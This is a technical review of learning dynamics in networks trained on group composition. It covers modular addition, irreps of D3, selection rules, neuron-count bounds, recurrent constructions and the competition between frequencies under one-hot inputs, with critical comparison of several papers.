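Leaked frequencies usually seem to disappear by the end of training. In the networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which were trained on all pairs of inputs, each weight vector ended with a single frequency and its conjugate. This is consistent with a leak that fades as the phases become balanced, but we can't tell from the final weights how much of another frequency a neuron contained during the drop.

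## Other finite groups and longer products

Modular addition combines two elements of a cyclic group, and their order does not matter. Marchetti and colleagues extend the AGF analysis to every finite group, including those in which order matters, and to products of more than two elements. In their theory, a network still learns the task in steps, but each step may involve a matrix instead of a single frequency.

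### The symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: three rotations, by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the six, so they form a group, D3. If you rotate the triangle by 120 degrees and then reflect it in a fixed line, it ends up in a different position than if you reflect it first. Groups like D3, in which the order matters, are called non-Abelian, while cyclic groups are Abelian.

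A representation ρ assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is an irreducible representation, or irrep, if no change of coordinates splits its matrices into smaller blocks. D3 has three irreps.

| Irrep of D3 | Dimension | Value for a rotation | Value for a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rotation | 2 | 2 × 2 rotation matrix | 2 × 2 reflection matrix |

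The sign irrep shows only whether a symmetry flips the triangle over. The rotation irrep consists of the matrices that move the triangle in the plane, so it distinguishes all six symmetries. In any finite group, the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of elements, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

For the cyclic group with p elements, all p irreps have dimension 1. The k-th assigns the complex number e^(2πika/p) to the element a, so the irreps are the Fourier frequencies. The group Fourier transform extends the ordinary one to any finite group G:

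x̂[ρ] = Σ ρ(g)† x[g], with the sum running over all g in G.

The symbol † means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. If ρ has dimension n, then x̂[ρ] is an n × n matrix. As with ordinary frequencies, the squared length of x is a sum of separate contributions:

‖x‖² = (1/|G|) Σ n ‖x̂[ρ]‖²,

where |G| is the number of elements, ‖x̂[ρ]‖² is the sum of the squared absolute values of the matrix entries, and the sum runs over all irreps.

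### Predicting a product of k elements

The network receives k group elements g₁, …, g_k and has to output the vector for their product. As before, the vector for each element g is a reordering of a fixed encoding vector x. This vector, x_g, has the entry x[gh] at position h. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over all |G|^k sequences.

Each neuron has k input vectors u₁, …, u_k and one output vector w, and computes

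σ(⟨u₁, x_g₁⟩ + … + ⟨u_k, x_g_k⟩) w,

where σ is a polynomial of degree k, such as z^k. With k = 2 and σ(z) = z², this is the network for modular addition.

The degree has to match the number of elements. As in modular addition, a term that leaves out one of the elements has zero average inner product with the centered target. Only terms that depend on all k elements can help, and a polynomial of degree k has just one:

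k! ⟨u₁, x_g₁⟩ ⟨u₂, x_g₂⟩ ⋯ ⟨u_k, x_g_k⟩ w.

For k = 2 this is the familiar 2AB. All the other terms are errors that several neurons have to cancel together.

### The selection rule

On a plateau, a dormant neuron's utility is a sum with one term for each irrep that the network has not yet learned. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the neurons with the highest utility consist of a single irrep ρ and its conjugate. It is the one with the highest value of

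‖x̂[ρ]‖_op^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2).

Here ‖ ‖_op is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. C is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 otherwise.

The numerator generalizes the cubed coefficient of modular addition to k inputs and one target. The denominator comes from the fixed length of the neuron. For a weight vector of fixed length, the formula for the squared length makes the size of the Fourier matrix at an irrep proportional to 1/√(Cn). The utility contains a product of k + 1 such matrices, which divides it by (Cn)^((k+1)/2), and its normalization multiplies it by Cn.

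For a cyclic group and k = 2, the score of an ordinary frequency ξ is |x̂[ξ]|³/√2. This puts the frequencies in the same order as before, with the same advantage of √2 for the frequency p/2. Longer products increase the differences between scores. Halving a coefficient divides the score by 8 for k = 2 and by 64 for k = 5.

The theorem requires x to be centered, each x̂[ρ] to be either invertible or zero, and the scores of the irreps in x to be distinct. Almost every x meets the last two conditions, but one-hot vectors often have tied scores.

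In the highest-utility neurons, the Fourier matrices of the weight vectors have rank one, so each is a column times a row. A matrix of higher rank would divide the neuron's limited length among several directions, and multiplying three or more such matrices would waste part of that length. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that training produces rank-one matrices for products of two elements with one-hot inputs. From almost every random start, each neuron approaches a single irrep with rank-one matrices, and each of its three matrices becomes proportional to a product involving the other two. For a cyclic group, this proportionality reduces to the phase condition.

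That theorem assumes that the length of every weight vector is fixed and uses an approximate loss that is accurate while the outputs are small, so it describes neurons on the plateau, not during the drop. A neuron may not approach the irrep with the highest score, because weaker irreps have their own local maxima, as weaker frequencies do, and the starting weights determine which maximum the neuron reaches. In a test on a non-Abelian group with 21 elements, the second singular value of the neurons' matrices shrank toward zero relative to the first, as the theorem predicts.

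Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of elements from Abelian and non-Abelian groups. The networks learned the irreps one at a time in the predicted order. But the researchers had chosen the encoding x to produce clear steps, with well-separated coefficients that were usually larger for irreps of lower dimension. Those coefficients alone would give much the same order, so these runs provide little evidence about the effect of dimension.

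### One-hot inputs for the triangle

A centered one-hot vector is a better test because every nontrivial irrep has the same operator norm. For D3 it has the entry 5/6 at the identity and −1/6 at the other five elements. The sign irrep's coefficient is

5/6 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1,

and the rotation irrep's coefficient is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which also has operator norm 1. Only the denominator of the score differs between them.

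| Elements in the product, k | Score of the sign irrep | Score of the rotation irrep | Operator norm at which the rotation irrep would draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.26 |

The sign irrep should therefore come first, by a margin that grows with k. But a modest increase in the rotation irrep's coefficient would reverse the order even for long products. The value in the last column never exceeds √2, because the exponent in the score's numerator also increases with k.

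Marchetti and colleagues tested the prediction with these inputs for k from 2 to 5. The time between learning the sign irrep and learning the rotation irrep grew with k, as they expected. However, they also raised the scale of the starting weights with k, from 0.0000002 for k = 2 to 0.00005 for k = 3, 0.0005 for k = 4 and 0.002 for k = 5. They also used a learning rate of 0.00005 for k = 2 and 0.0001 in the other runs.

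Training on long products is more practical with larger starting weights, because the plateau would otherwise last too long. A dormant neuron of length ℓ and direction n follows dℓ/dt = (k + 1)ℓ^k U(n), so the time it stays dormant is proportional to 1/ℓ₀^(k−1), where ℓ₀ is its starting length. Dividing ℓ₀ by ten makes this time ten times longer for k = 2 and 10,000 times longer for k = 5.

These changes make it harder to compare the gaps. Under gradient flow with learning rate η and starting scale α, all waits are proportional to 1/(ηα^(k−1)), which is about 6,000 times larger at the k = 5 settings than at the k = 2 settings. The gap could therefore be longer even if the bias toward low dimensions stayed the same. The ratio of the two learning times would be a better measure, because changing the scale or the learning rate multiplies both times by the same factor when the weights are small.

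The starting weights also complicate the prediction. The rotation irrep accounts for four of the six independent directions in each weight vector and the sign irrep for only one, so a random neuron has on average four times as much squared length in the rotation irrep. With one-hot inputs and Gaussian weights, this difference initially offsets the rotation irrep's lower maximum utility. For real irreps and a given k, a direct calculation shows that the root-mean-square gradient, relative to the size of the weights it acts on, is the same for every dimension n. A typical neuron is therefore not much more likely to turn toward the sign irrep just because that irrep has a higher maximum utility.

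*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that, in experiments with pairs of permutations of four objects, more neurons learned irreps of higher dimension, although the highest utility of those irreps was lower. The paper attributes this to the larger share of the starting weights at those irreps. This is consistent with the selection rule, because the irrep that most neurons learn need not be the one the network learns first. In a very wide network, the fastest neurons at each irrep should be those that happen to start near its best direction, and the score should determine which of these neurons are fastest overall.

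### The order of irreps in earlier experiments

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had studied the same question experimentally in *A Toy Model of Universality*, before there was a theory for it. They expected networks to learn simple irreps before complex ones and tried dimension as a measure of complexity. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to combine permutations of five objects. The group of these permutations has 120 elements, and its nontrivial irreps have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

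In the run that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the network learned the sign irrep after about 250 passes through the training data and a four-dimensional irrep after about 50,000. Across 50 random starts, the sign irrep consistently came first. Lower-dimensional irreps generally came earlier, but not always, and different networks learned different sets of irreps. The researchers took this variation as evidence against strong universality, the hypothesis that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits.

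Marchetti and colleagues argue that their selection rule establishes a form of strong universality after all, and that the order was hard to see because the effect of dimension is small for k = 2. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. With one-hot inputs, they are 1 for the sign irrep, 0.50 for dimension 4, 0.45 for dimension 5 and 0.41 for dimension 6. The sign irrep scores far higher than the others, which are so close that random starting weights could easily change their order.

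The rule does not explain everything Chughtai and colleagues found. Their networks learned one of the two four-dimensional irreps considerably more often than the other, even though both have the same score. The tied scores also violate a condition of the theorem, and the theory does not cover training on only part of the table, ReLU or weight decay, all of which Chughtai and colleagues used. Weight decay may affect which irreps a network keeps, but the rule concerns only the order in which it learns them.

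### How many neurons a product needs

As in the cyclic case, Marchetti and colleagues assume that a whole group of neurons at an irrep ρ activates together. They prove that neurons consisting only of ρ and its conjugate cannot lower the loss below

½‖x‖² − C n ‖x̂[ρ]‖² / (2|G|).

A large enough group reaches this bound, and its output is then exactly the part of the target that belongs to ρ and its conjugate. For D3 with centered one-hot inputs, the loss starts at 5/12, or about 0.417. Learning the sign irrep lowers it to 1/3, and learning the rotation irrep then lowers it to zero. The smaller drop comes first because the rotation irrep has lower utility, even though it contributes more to the loss.

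To reach the bound, the neurons have to cancel every term that does not contain all k inputs. For two inputs, two squares are enough:

z₁z₂ = ¼[(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²].

For three inputs, four cubes do the same:

z₁z₂z₃ = (1/24)[(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)³ − (z₁ + z₂ − z₃)³ − (z₁ − z₂ + z₃)³ − (−z₁ + z₂ + z₃)³].

The general identity is

z₁z₂⋯z_k = (1/(k! 2^k)) Σ ε₁ε₂⋯ε_k σ(ε₁z₁ + … + ε_k z_k),

where each εⱼ is 1 or −1 and the sum runs over all 2^k choices. If a term contains some zⱼ an even number of times, or not at all, its contributions for εⱼ = 1 and εⱼ = −1 cancel. The terms that survive contain every variable an odd number of times. Since σ has degree k, the only possibility is the product in which each variable appears once. In the network, each choice of signs corresponds to a neuron whose input vectors have those signs and whose output vector has the sign ε₁ε₂⋯ε_k.

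If σ(z) = z^k, reversing all the signs leaves each term unchanged, so 2^(k−1) neurons suffice. Marchetti and colleagues cite a theorem from algebra that fewer k-th powers cannot add up to the product. Such a network therefore needs exponentially many neurons to isolate the product term exactly.

Two other factors add to the number. Multiplying matrices entry by entry requires n^(k+1) separate products for an irrep of dimension n. For complex irreps, the product of real waves also contains unwanted waves in which some of the inputs enter with the opposite phase. Using k + 1 copies with evenly spaced phases cancels them. In total, a group of

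(k + 1) · 2^k · n^(k+1)

neurons is enough for one irrep and its conjugate. For an ordinary frequency with k = 2 and squared activation, this becomes 3 · 2 = 6, because only half of the 2^k sign choices are needed. The six neurons that learn a frequency in modular addition thus correspond to three phases with two sign choices each.

The general number of neurons is not always the smallest possible, because real irreps do not need the k + 1 copies. For D3 with pairs and squared activation, the sign irrep requires one product and the rotation irrep requires eight. Each product uses two neurons, so the total is 18, compared with 54 if each product is copied three times.

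For a cyclic group and σ(z) = z^k, it is sufficient to have (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) neurons for each of the ⌊p/2⌋ frequencies. Marchetti and colleagues compared this width with the results of 2,205 training runs, which covered cyclic groups with 2 to 22 elements, products of 2 to 6 elements, and 21 widths from 18 to 378 neurons. Each run ended when the loss had fallen by 99.9 percent or after a million steps.

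| Elements in the product, k | Sufficient neurons per frequency | Sufficient width for p = 22 | Largest p in the runs for which 378 neurons are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 66 | 22 |
| 3 | 16 | 176 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 440 | 19 |
| 5 | 96 | 1,056 | 7 |
| 6 | 224 | 2,464 | 3 |

The width needed for successful training grew with p and k, consistent with the formula. Networks somewhat narrower than predicted often reached a low loss without learning the task exactly, and their training tended to be unstable. The runs give much less information about long products, because most networks for k = 5 and k = 6 were too narrow to meet the condition. The construction proves only that the formula's width is sufficient, although the plot's caption calls it a lower bound for perfect learning. The algebraic theorem supports the exponential growth but not the exact position of the line.

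An earlier result used more neurons. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied the addition of k numbers modulo a prime p as a classification task. They proved that 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons are enough to reach the largest possible margin, which is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong score when the overall size of the weights is fixed. They noted that fewer neurons might be enough.

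For k = 4 and p = 47, the formula of Li and colleagues gives 2,944 neurons for a network that has to reach the largest margin, while that of Marchetti and colleagues gives 920 for one that has to reproduce the encoding vectors exactly. Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons on half of the roughly 4.9 million sequences. Almost every neuron ended with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. This shows that neurons can also specialize when the task has four inputs, but not the order in which they learned the frequencies.

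### Whether neurons stay on one irrep

The lower bound on the loss applies only to neurons that stay aligned with their irrep. Marchetti and colleagues explicitly assume that the newly active neurons remain aligned with ρ while they minimize the loss. They need this assumption to connect the selection rule, which describes one plateau, to a prediction for the whole course of training.

They prove part of the assumption. Their lemma shows that if the output contained only the product term, without the errors, the gradient of the loss would have no component toward any other irrep. The assumption would therefore hold if the errors were zero throughout training. But the full loss also includes the average squared size of the errors, and this term can push a neuron toward other irreps. In modular addition, it causes the leak from frequency ξ to 3ξ.

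Longer products allow more leaks of this kind. For a cyclic group and σ(z) = z^k, the gradient contains powers of cos(ωa) up to the (2k − 1)th, where ω is again 2πξ/p. Only the odd powers remain after averaging over the other inputs. An unbalanced group at frequency ξ can therefore leak into 3ξ, 5ξ and so on up to (2k − 1)ξ, as long as x contains those frequencies. With three inputs, it can leak into 3ξ and 5ξ.

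In D3, the rotation irrep can also leak into the sign irrep. If a neuron contains only the rotation irrep, and A is the inner product of its first input vector with x_g₁, then A³ as a function on the group generally contains some of the sign irrep. The gradient can therefore add the sign irrep to the neuron's input weights. A neuron at the sign irrep has no such leak because cubing 1 or −1 leaves it unchanged.

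To test the assumption, Marchetti and colleagues measured the fraction of each neuron's Fourier power in its strongest irrep during training. With smaller starting weights, the neurons concentrated on one irrep more quickly and stayed close to it while the loss dropped. This supports the assumption as an approximation, but a small leak into other irreps would be hard to see in this measurement. In the single-neuron example for modular addition, frequency 3 reached about a sixth of the amplitude of frequency 1 in the input weights, which is only about 2 percent of the neuron's squared length.

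### Recurrent and deeper networks

The exponential width comes from combining all k elements in a single layer. Group operations are associative, so a network can instead multiply two elements, then multiply the result by the next one, and so on, which only requires combining pairs.

Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network, one that reads the elements in order and reuses the same weights at each step. Its hidden vector h starts with a combination of the first two elements. For each further element g, the network replaces h by

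σ(W_mix h + W_drive x_g), with σ(z) = z²,

and at the end a matrix W_out converts h into the answer.

The weights come from a two-layer network that already combines pairs perfectly. Let W_left and W_right be the parts of its first layer that read the left and right factors. The recurrent network uses W_right as W_drive, and sets

W_mix = W_left W_out.

At each step, W_out turns the hidden vector into the vector for the product so far, and W_left takes that vector as the left factor of the next product. The network therefore needs no more neurons for a long sequence than for a pair. For addition modulo 21, 60 neurons are enough for a sequence of any length k, while the two-layer construction uses 2,240 neurons for six numbers.

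In this solution, W_mix connects two neurons only if they belong to the same irrep or to conjugate irreps, because weight vectors from any other pair of irreps are orthogonal. The matrix is therefore block-diagonal when the neurons are ordered by irrep, with conjugates together.

Marchetti and colleagues looked for this structure in recurrent networks trained on the group of pairs of numbers with each coordinate added modulo n. The networks learned the irreps one at a time. The output weights specialized in individual irreps, and W_mix became approximately block diagonal. This is some evidence that gradient descent can find a solution similar to the constructed one. However, the group is Abelian, so the experiment did not test whether a recurrent network learns the same way when the order of the elements matters.

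A deep feedforward network can combine neighboring elements in parallel. With eight elements, the first layer computes four products of pairs, the second combines these into two, and the third computes the final result. For k elements, the number of layers grows like log₂ k. If one pair needs H neurons, the whole network needs (k − 1)H. For eight numbers modulo 21, that is 420 neurons in three hidden layers, compared with 11,520 in the two-layer construction.

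These constructions prove that efficient solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Marchetti and colleagues report no training experiments for deep feedforward networks, and they regard their evidence for recurrent networks as partial. Extending AGF to either kind of network would require a new theory of training, because the utility of a neuron in one layer depends on what the other layers have learned.

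## One-hot inputs: when all frequencies are equally strong

In the running example, frequency 1 is usually learned first because its coefficient is twice as large as that of frequency 3. Most experiments on modular addition instead use one-hot inputs, whose Fourier coefficients all have size 1. For odd p, every frequency then has the same growth constant, g_k = √(2/p³), and the same highest utility. Each frequency also adds the same amount to the loss. With p = 23 and centered inputs, the loss starts at 11/23, about 0.48, and each of the 11 frequencies contributes 1/23. The order in which the network learns the frequencies therefore depends on the starting weights.

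### How random weights break the tie

With one-hot inputs, a frequency's clock in a given neuron depends only on the amplitudes and phases of the neuron's waves at that frequency. When p is odd, Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution at every frequency, so each frequency is equally likely to be learned first, and a different random initialization usually gives a different order.

The size of the weights determines whether the arrivals look like separate steps. In one example, p = 23 and there are two balanced groups of six neurons at different frequencies. All the waves have the right phases, but those in one group start with 10 percent more amplitude.

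| Starting wave lengths | Clocks | Gap | Rise from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 709 and 780 | 71 | 150 |
| 0.011 and 0.010 | 7,091 and 7,800 | 709 | 150 |
| 0.0011 and 0.0010 | 70,906 and 77,997 | 7,091 | 150 |

With the largest weights, the two rises overlap and produce a single drop in the loss, but with smaller weights the same 10 percent difference separates the rises.

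In a two-layer linear network, equally strong modes rise together however small the initial weights are. A mode of strength s that starts with weights 10 percent larger leads by only about 0.095/s, far less than its rise time of 2.2/s. The third weight factor turns a small random advantage into a visible gap.

In practice, neurons do not activate in complete groups. When the coefficients are far apart, most neurons at the strongest frequency activate before any at the next one, but when the coefficients are equal, neurons at different frequencies activate in mixed order. If the neurons' frequencies are independent and each of the 11 is equally likely, the second neuron to activate has about a 10 in 11 chance of having a different frequency from the first. The network then learns several frequencies at once, each with an incomplete group of neurons, so the loss should fall in many small steps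 or along a smooth slope rather than in 11 equal steps.

Adding neurons makes the frequencies activate closer together in time. With Gaussian weights, the activation times of the fastest neurons at different frequencies typically differ by a fraction of the total wait that shrinks roughly like 1/ln H, where H is the number of neurons. The outcome therefore depends on the order of limits. If H stays fixed and the starting weights shrink, the activations separate completely, as in Yarotsky and colleagues' theorem for a related model. If the starting weights stay fixed and H grows, all frequencies rise together.

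### The exception at p/2

For even p, frequency p/2 is a real irrep and keeps its √2 advantage in utility even when all coefficients are equal. But a random neuron has, on average, only half as much squared length at p/2 as at any other frequency. For a typical neuron, the two effects cancel, as they do for the sign and rotation irreps of D3.

In a very wide network, the fastest neurons determine the order, so frequency p/2 should be learned first, though this advantage appears only slowly as the network gets wider. The resulting drop is also easy to miss because it is only 1/(2p), half as large as the others. Two neurons are enough to complete it.

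*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* includes an experiment on a 30-element group equivalent to addition modulo 30. Of the group's 29 nontrivial irreps, 28 form conjugate pairs and the other, frequency 15, is its own conjugate. Each neuron still specialized in a single frequency. Neurons at frequency 15 had only a sign, plus or minus, while the others had a continuous phase. The experiment shows which frequency each neuron ended up with, but not whether frequency 15 was learned early.

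### What trained one-hot networks contain

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He et al.) examines one-hot inputs in detail. It trains a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs for p = 23, using cross-entropy and AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Each neuron uses the same weight vector for both inputs, so u = v.

After training, every neuron's weights were close to cosines of a single frequency, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, the usual alignment condition when both inputs share a phase. Within each frequency, the phases spread almost evenly around the circle, and all neurons had similar amplitudes.

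He and colleagues then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still answered every pair correctly with |z|, z² or z⁴, but its accuracy was only about 4 percent with z or z³, roughly chance for 23 possible answers. ReLU equals ½(z + |z|), and when the phases are evenly spread, the contributions of the z term cancel across neurons. This leaves the |z| term to solve the task, and it is an even function, like the square in the theory. Wang and colleagues similarly found that networks trained with tanh, which has no quadratic term in its expansion around zero, generalized poorly.

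Using the same input vector for a and b leaves errors that separate vectors could cancel. A neuron's unwanted wave cos(c′ − 2a′) has the phase s_w − 2s_u. When both inputs have the same phase, alignment makes this phase zero in every neuron, so the waves add up. The same happens with b, so the wrong answers 2a and 2b each get half the boost of the right answer a + b. The right answer still has the highest score, and cross-entropy can approach zero if the network keeps scaling up its output. With squared error, these extra peaks would prevent an exact fit.

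The match between ReLU and squaring is only approximate in another respect. If a ReLU neuron starts at a single frequency k, training also pushes its input vector toward the odd multiples 3k, 5k and higher, and its output vector toward 2k, 3k and higher multiples. (The printed proposition restricts the output vector to odd multiples, but in the proof's formulas and the experiment the restriction applies to the input vector.) For large p, the push toward the r-th multiple falls off like 1/r². By the proof's formula, the push on an aligned neuron's input vector toward 3k is still 60 percent as strong as the push toward k. In the experiment, however, only small amounts of the other frequencies had appeared after 30,000 steps.

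### Why cross-entropy starts the same race

Kunin and colleagues use squared error, while most one-hot experiments use cross-entropy, but this makes little difference on the first plateau. Under cross-entropy, the residual is the one-hot target minus the network's predicted probabilities. When the output is zero, every answer has probability 1/p, so the residual is the one-hot target with 1/p subtracted from each entry, which is the centered one-hot target of the squared-error problem.

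The two losses differ once the outputs are large. With cross-entropy, no output size removes a learned frequency from the residual, because increasing the correct answer's logit relative to the others always lowers the loss.

For small weights and squared activation, He and colleagues derive equations for each frequency in each neuron. Let U and W be the amplitudes of the input and output waves, and let φ be twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then approximately

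dU/dt = 2pUW cos φ,

dW/dt = pU² cos φ,

dφ/dt = −p(4W + U²/W) sin φ.

In the paper, the last equation has a minus sign between the two terms, but the paper's separate equations for the two phases require a plus. As with squared error, each frequency in each neuron evolves independently, and its phases align as it grows.

### Which frequency wins inside a neuron

He et al. call the competition between a neuron's frequencies a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's starting amplitude and phase act like a ticket drawn at random. In their simulations, the winning frequency typically had large starting amplitudes and a small phase error. The same pattern held when they varied both quantities and compared the amplitudes after 10,000 steps.

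They prove a narrower result. Two of their theorems assume that each neuron starts with only one frequency, so frequencies don't compete. These theorems show that the phases align and that the other frequencies stay negligible while the weights remain within a constant factor of their starting size. A corollary allows many frequencies but gives them all the same starting amplitude, so only the phases determine which one dominates. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by the same four authors and Fengzhuo Zhang, treats the opposite case, in which the phases are already right and the amplitudes differ.

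| Result | Assumed start | Outcome inside a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, theorems | One frequency | Frequency persists and phases align |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, corollary | Equal amplitudes, random phases | Smallest phase error wins, with high probability |
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, competition theorem | Right phases, different amplitudes | Largest amplitude wins |
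| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, main theorem | Random weight vectors of fixed length | One irrep wins, but the theorem does not identify it |
| Wang and colleagues, proposition | Any nonzero amplitudes | First frequency to become infinite wins |

Wang and colleagues' result covers frequencies that differ in both initial amplitude and phase, and the activation clock shows how the two trade off. With separate input vectors, and with each frequency's three waves equal in amplitude, a frequency that is 90 degrees out of alignment still beats a perfectly aligned one if its initial amplitude is more than 21 percent larger. At 150 degrees, its initial amplitude has to be more than twice as large.

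Their proposition also allows for weight decay, which subtracts λ times each wave from its growth rate. Because all waves lose the same fraction per unit of time, we can factor out e^(−λt) and replace the time t by

s = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

As a function of s, the waves follow the same equations as without weight decay. Since s never reaches 1/λ, a frequency whose clock is later than 1/λ never becomes large. An earlier clock T runs out at time −ln(1 − λT)/λ. Weight decay keeps the clocks in the same order but stretches the gaps between late ones. For example, clocks of 0.8/λ and 0.9/λ run out at about 1.61/λ and 2.30/λ.

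The fixed vector lengths in the June 2026 paper have much the same effect. To keep the lengths constant, the training rule shrinks every wave in a neuron by the same fraction at each moment, though this fraction changes over time. This changes the speed of the competition but not its winner. So for Abelian groups, all the competition results in the table follow the same rule that the frequency with the earliest clock wins the neuron.

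### Deriving the waves from the training data

Most analyses of modular addition begin by writing the weights as Fourier waves. Wang and colleagues object that this assumes the structure a theory should explain. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, they start instead from statistics of the training data and show that these lead to Fourier waves.

Their most important statistic is the probability that the second input is y and the answer is z, given that the first input is a. On the full table, this is 1/p if z = a + y modulo p, and zero otherwise. For each a, these probabilities form a p × p matrix that shifts the entries of a vector by a places and multiplies them by 1/p.

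Two shifts give the same result in either order, so all p shift matrices share a set of eigenvectors. If shifting a vector by one place only multiplies it by a number, each entry is that number times the one before it. After p places the entries return to the first one, so the number must be a p-th root of 1. So the eigenvectors are the complex Fourier waves. Since the leading part of the gradient depends on the data through these matrices, each frequency has its own approximate equation.

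Wang and colleagues compared this leading part with the true gradient during training on incomplete, partly mislabeled data and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher. They also tested the competition between frequencies with p = 7 and 50 GELU neurons. They trained the real network on the full table and simulated the simplified equations from the same initial weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93 percent of those, the network and the simulation ended at the same frequency. Chance agreement would be about a third, since there are only three frequencies. The result supports the equations' prediction of which frequency wins in a neuron, though on a very small problem.

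The same method applies to other operations, such as bitwise exclusive or (XOR) on the numbers from 0 to 63. Here the shared eigenvectors are Hadamard vectors, whose entries are 1 and −1 up to a common scale. All the irreps of this group are real, so each resembles frequency p/2, and with one-hot inputs all 63 nontrivial ones are equally strong. In the trained network, neurons with larger weights tended to concentrate more strongly on a single Hadamard vector, as the analysis predicted.

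### From one neuron's choice to the whole network

If each neuron's starting weights determine which frequency it learns, a very wide network will cover all frequencies without any coordination between neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves an exact version of this for Abelian groups with an odd number of elements. In the limit of infinite width, neurons with one-hot inputs and randomly directed starting vectors spread evenly over the nontrivial irreps. Their phases also spread evenly, independently of the irrep. The even spread follows from the symmetry of the starting weights, which favor no irrep over another.

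If each of 512 neurons settles on one of 11 frequencies independently, each frequency gets about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that any frequency gets none is negligible. With 66 neurons, the average is six, and each frequency has about a 44 percent chance of getting fewer than that. A network this narrow can have six neurons for every frequency only if some neurons change frequency during training. In AGF, dormant neurons can do this once other neurons have learned their frequency.

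The proof of even spread leaves this interaction out. Its training procedure has two stages. In the first, the weight vectors turn while each neuron's contribution to the output stays small and fixed. In the second, the vectors stay fixed and the contributions grow. The loss is almost flat during the first stage and then falls rapidly. This single plateau and drop results from the procedure, because a neuron that aligns early cannot grow until the second stage, so it cannot remove its frequency from the residual before other neurons have aligned with theirs.

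The paper says it differs from Marchetti and colleagues' work in emphasis, since AGF focuses on the sequence of steps and the paper focuses on the patterns inside the neurons. The difference is larger, because the paper's two-stage procedure removes the race between neurons that produces a sequence. The paper also bounds the gap between training on its approximate loss and training on the true loss over any fixed time, but the bound grows exponentially with time and does not cover the infinite-time limit.

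He and colleagues report which frequency each neuron ends with in their p = 23 experiments, but not when the network learns each of the 11 frequencies, so these experiments do not establish an order across the network either. In a separate test, they built 128-neuron networks by hand with one, two, four or eight frequencies. The cross-entropy loss fell rapidly as the number of frequencies increased. If training added frequencies one at a time, the loss could therefore show it, but this test involved no training.

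He and colleagues note that with squared activation, a few neurons whose phases start well aligned can grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output, so that the others grow too little. They regard this as unstable training and suggest normalizing the gradient to prevent it. In AGF, this uneven growth is expected and produces the steps.

### Earlier accounts and the infinite-width limit

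Before these papers, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding and colleagues, 2024) had described modular addition as a competition among frequencies. Tian's 2024 work on exact solutions also included a heuristic account of training, which describes the network through sums over all its neurons rather than individually. In an appendix, He and colleagues compare their results with Tian's account. They don't compare them with AGF in this way, and describe it only in one sentence, as a trade-off between the utility of dormant neurons and the cost of active ones.

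Tian's account uses a modified squared error, keeps only part of the loss, and lets the number of neurons go to infinity. For each frequency k, let ρ_k be the sum over neurons of the product of their two input coefficients and their output coefficient at k, scaled so that 1 is the correct value. In He and colleagues' summary, it follows

dρ_k/dt = 2ζ_k(1 − ρ_k),

where ζ_k stays of constant order during training. Similar sums for mismatched frequencies go to zero.

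With one-hot inputs, symmetric Gaussian weights and odd p, no frequency differs from another, so in this limit they should all have the same ζ_k and rise together. If ζ_k stays roughly constant, there is also no long plateau, because the equation then has the same form as that of a linear network with a single matrix, where learning starts immediately.

The mismatched sums also give less information about individual neurons than the competition results do. They are zero if every neuron has a single frequency, but they can also be zero because contributions from neurons with mixed frequencies cancel. The equation for ρ_k therefore does not prove that neurons specialize.

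Wang and Wang (2025) made this approach rigorous in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*. According to He and colleagues, Wang and Wang treat the neurons as a continuous distribution that changes under gradient flow, subject to a symmetry condition. This describes the average behavior of infinitely many neurons, so it leaves out the random differences that could put one frequency ahead of another in a finite network.

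## What blurs or removes the steps

With one-hot inputs, equal coefficients can hide the steps even when training starts from very small weights. Other common choices can make the drops overlap, change their order or produce drops unrelated to a new frequency.

### Larger starting weights

Kunin and colleagues define the starting scale α so that a typical neuron starts at length α. Steps appear only when α is far below 1. At α = 1, a typical neuron is already long enough for AGF to count it as active, so there is no dormant phase. When α is very large, training enters the kernel regime, in which each weight changes so little relative to its size that the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. The network starts learning every part of the target immediately, much like the linear network with a single matrix.

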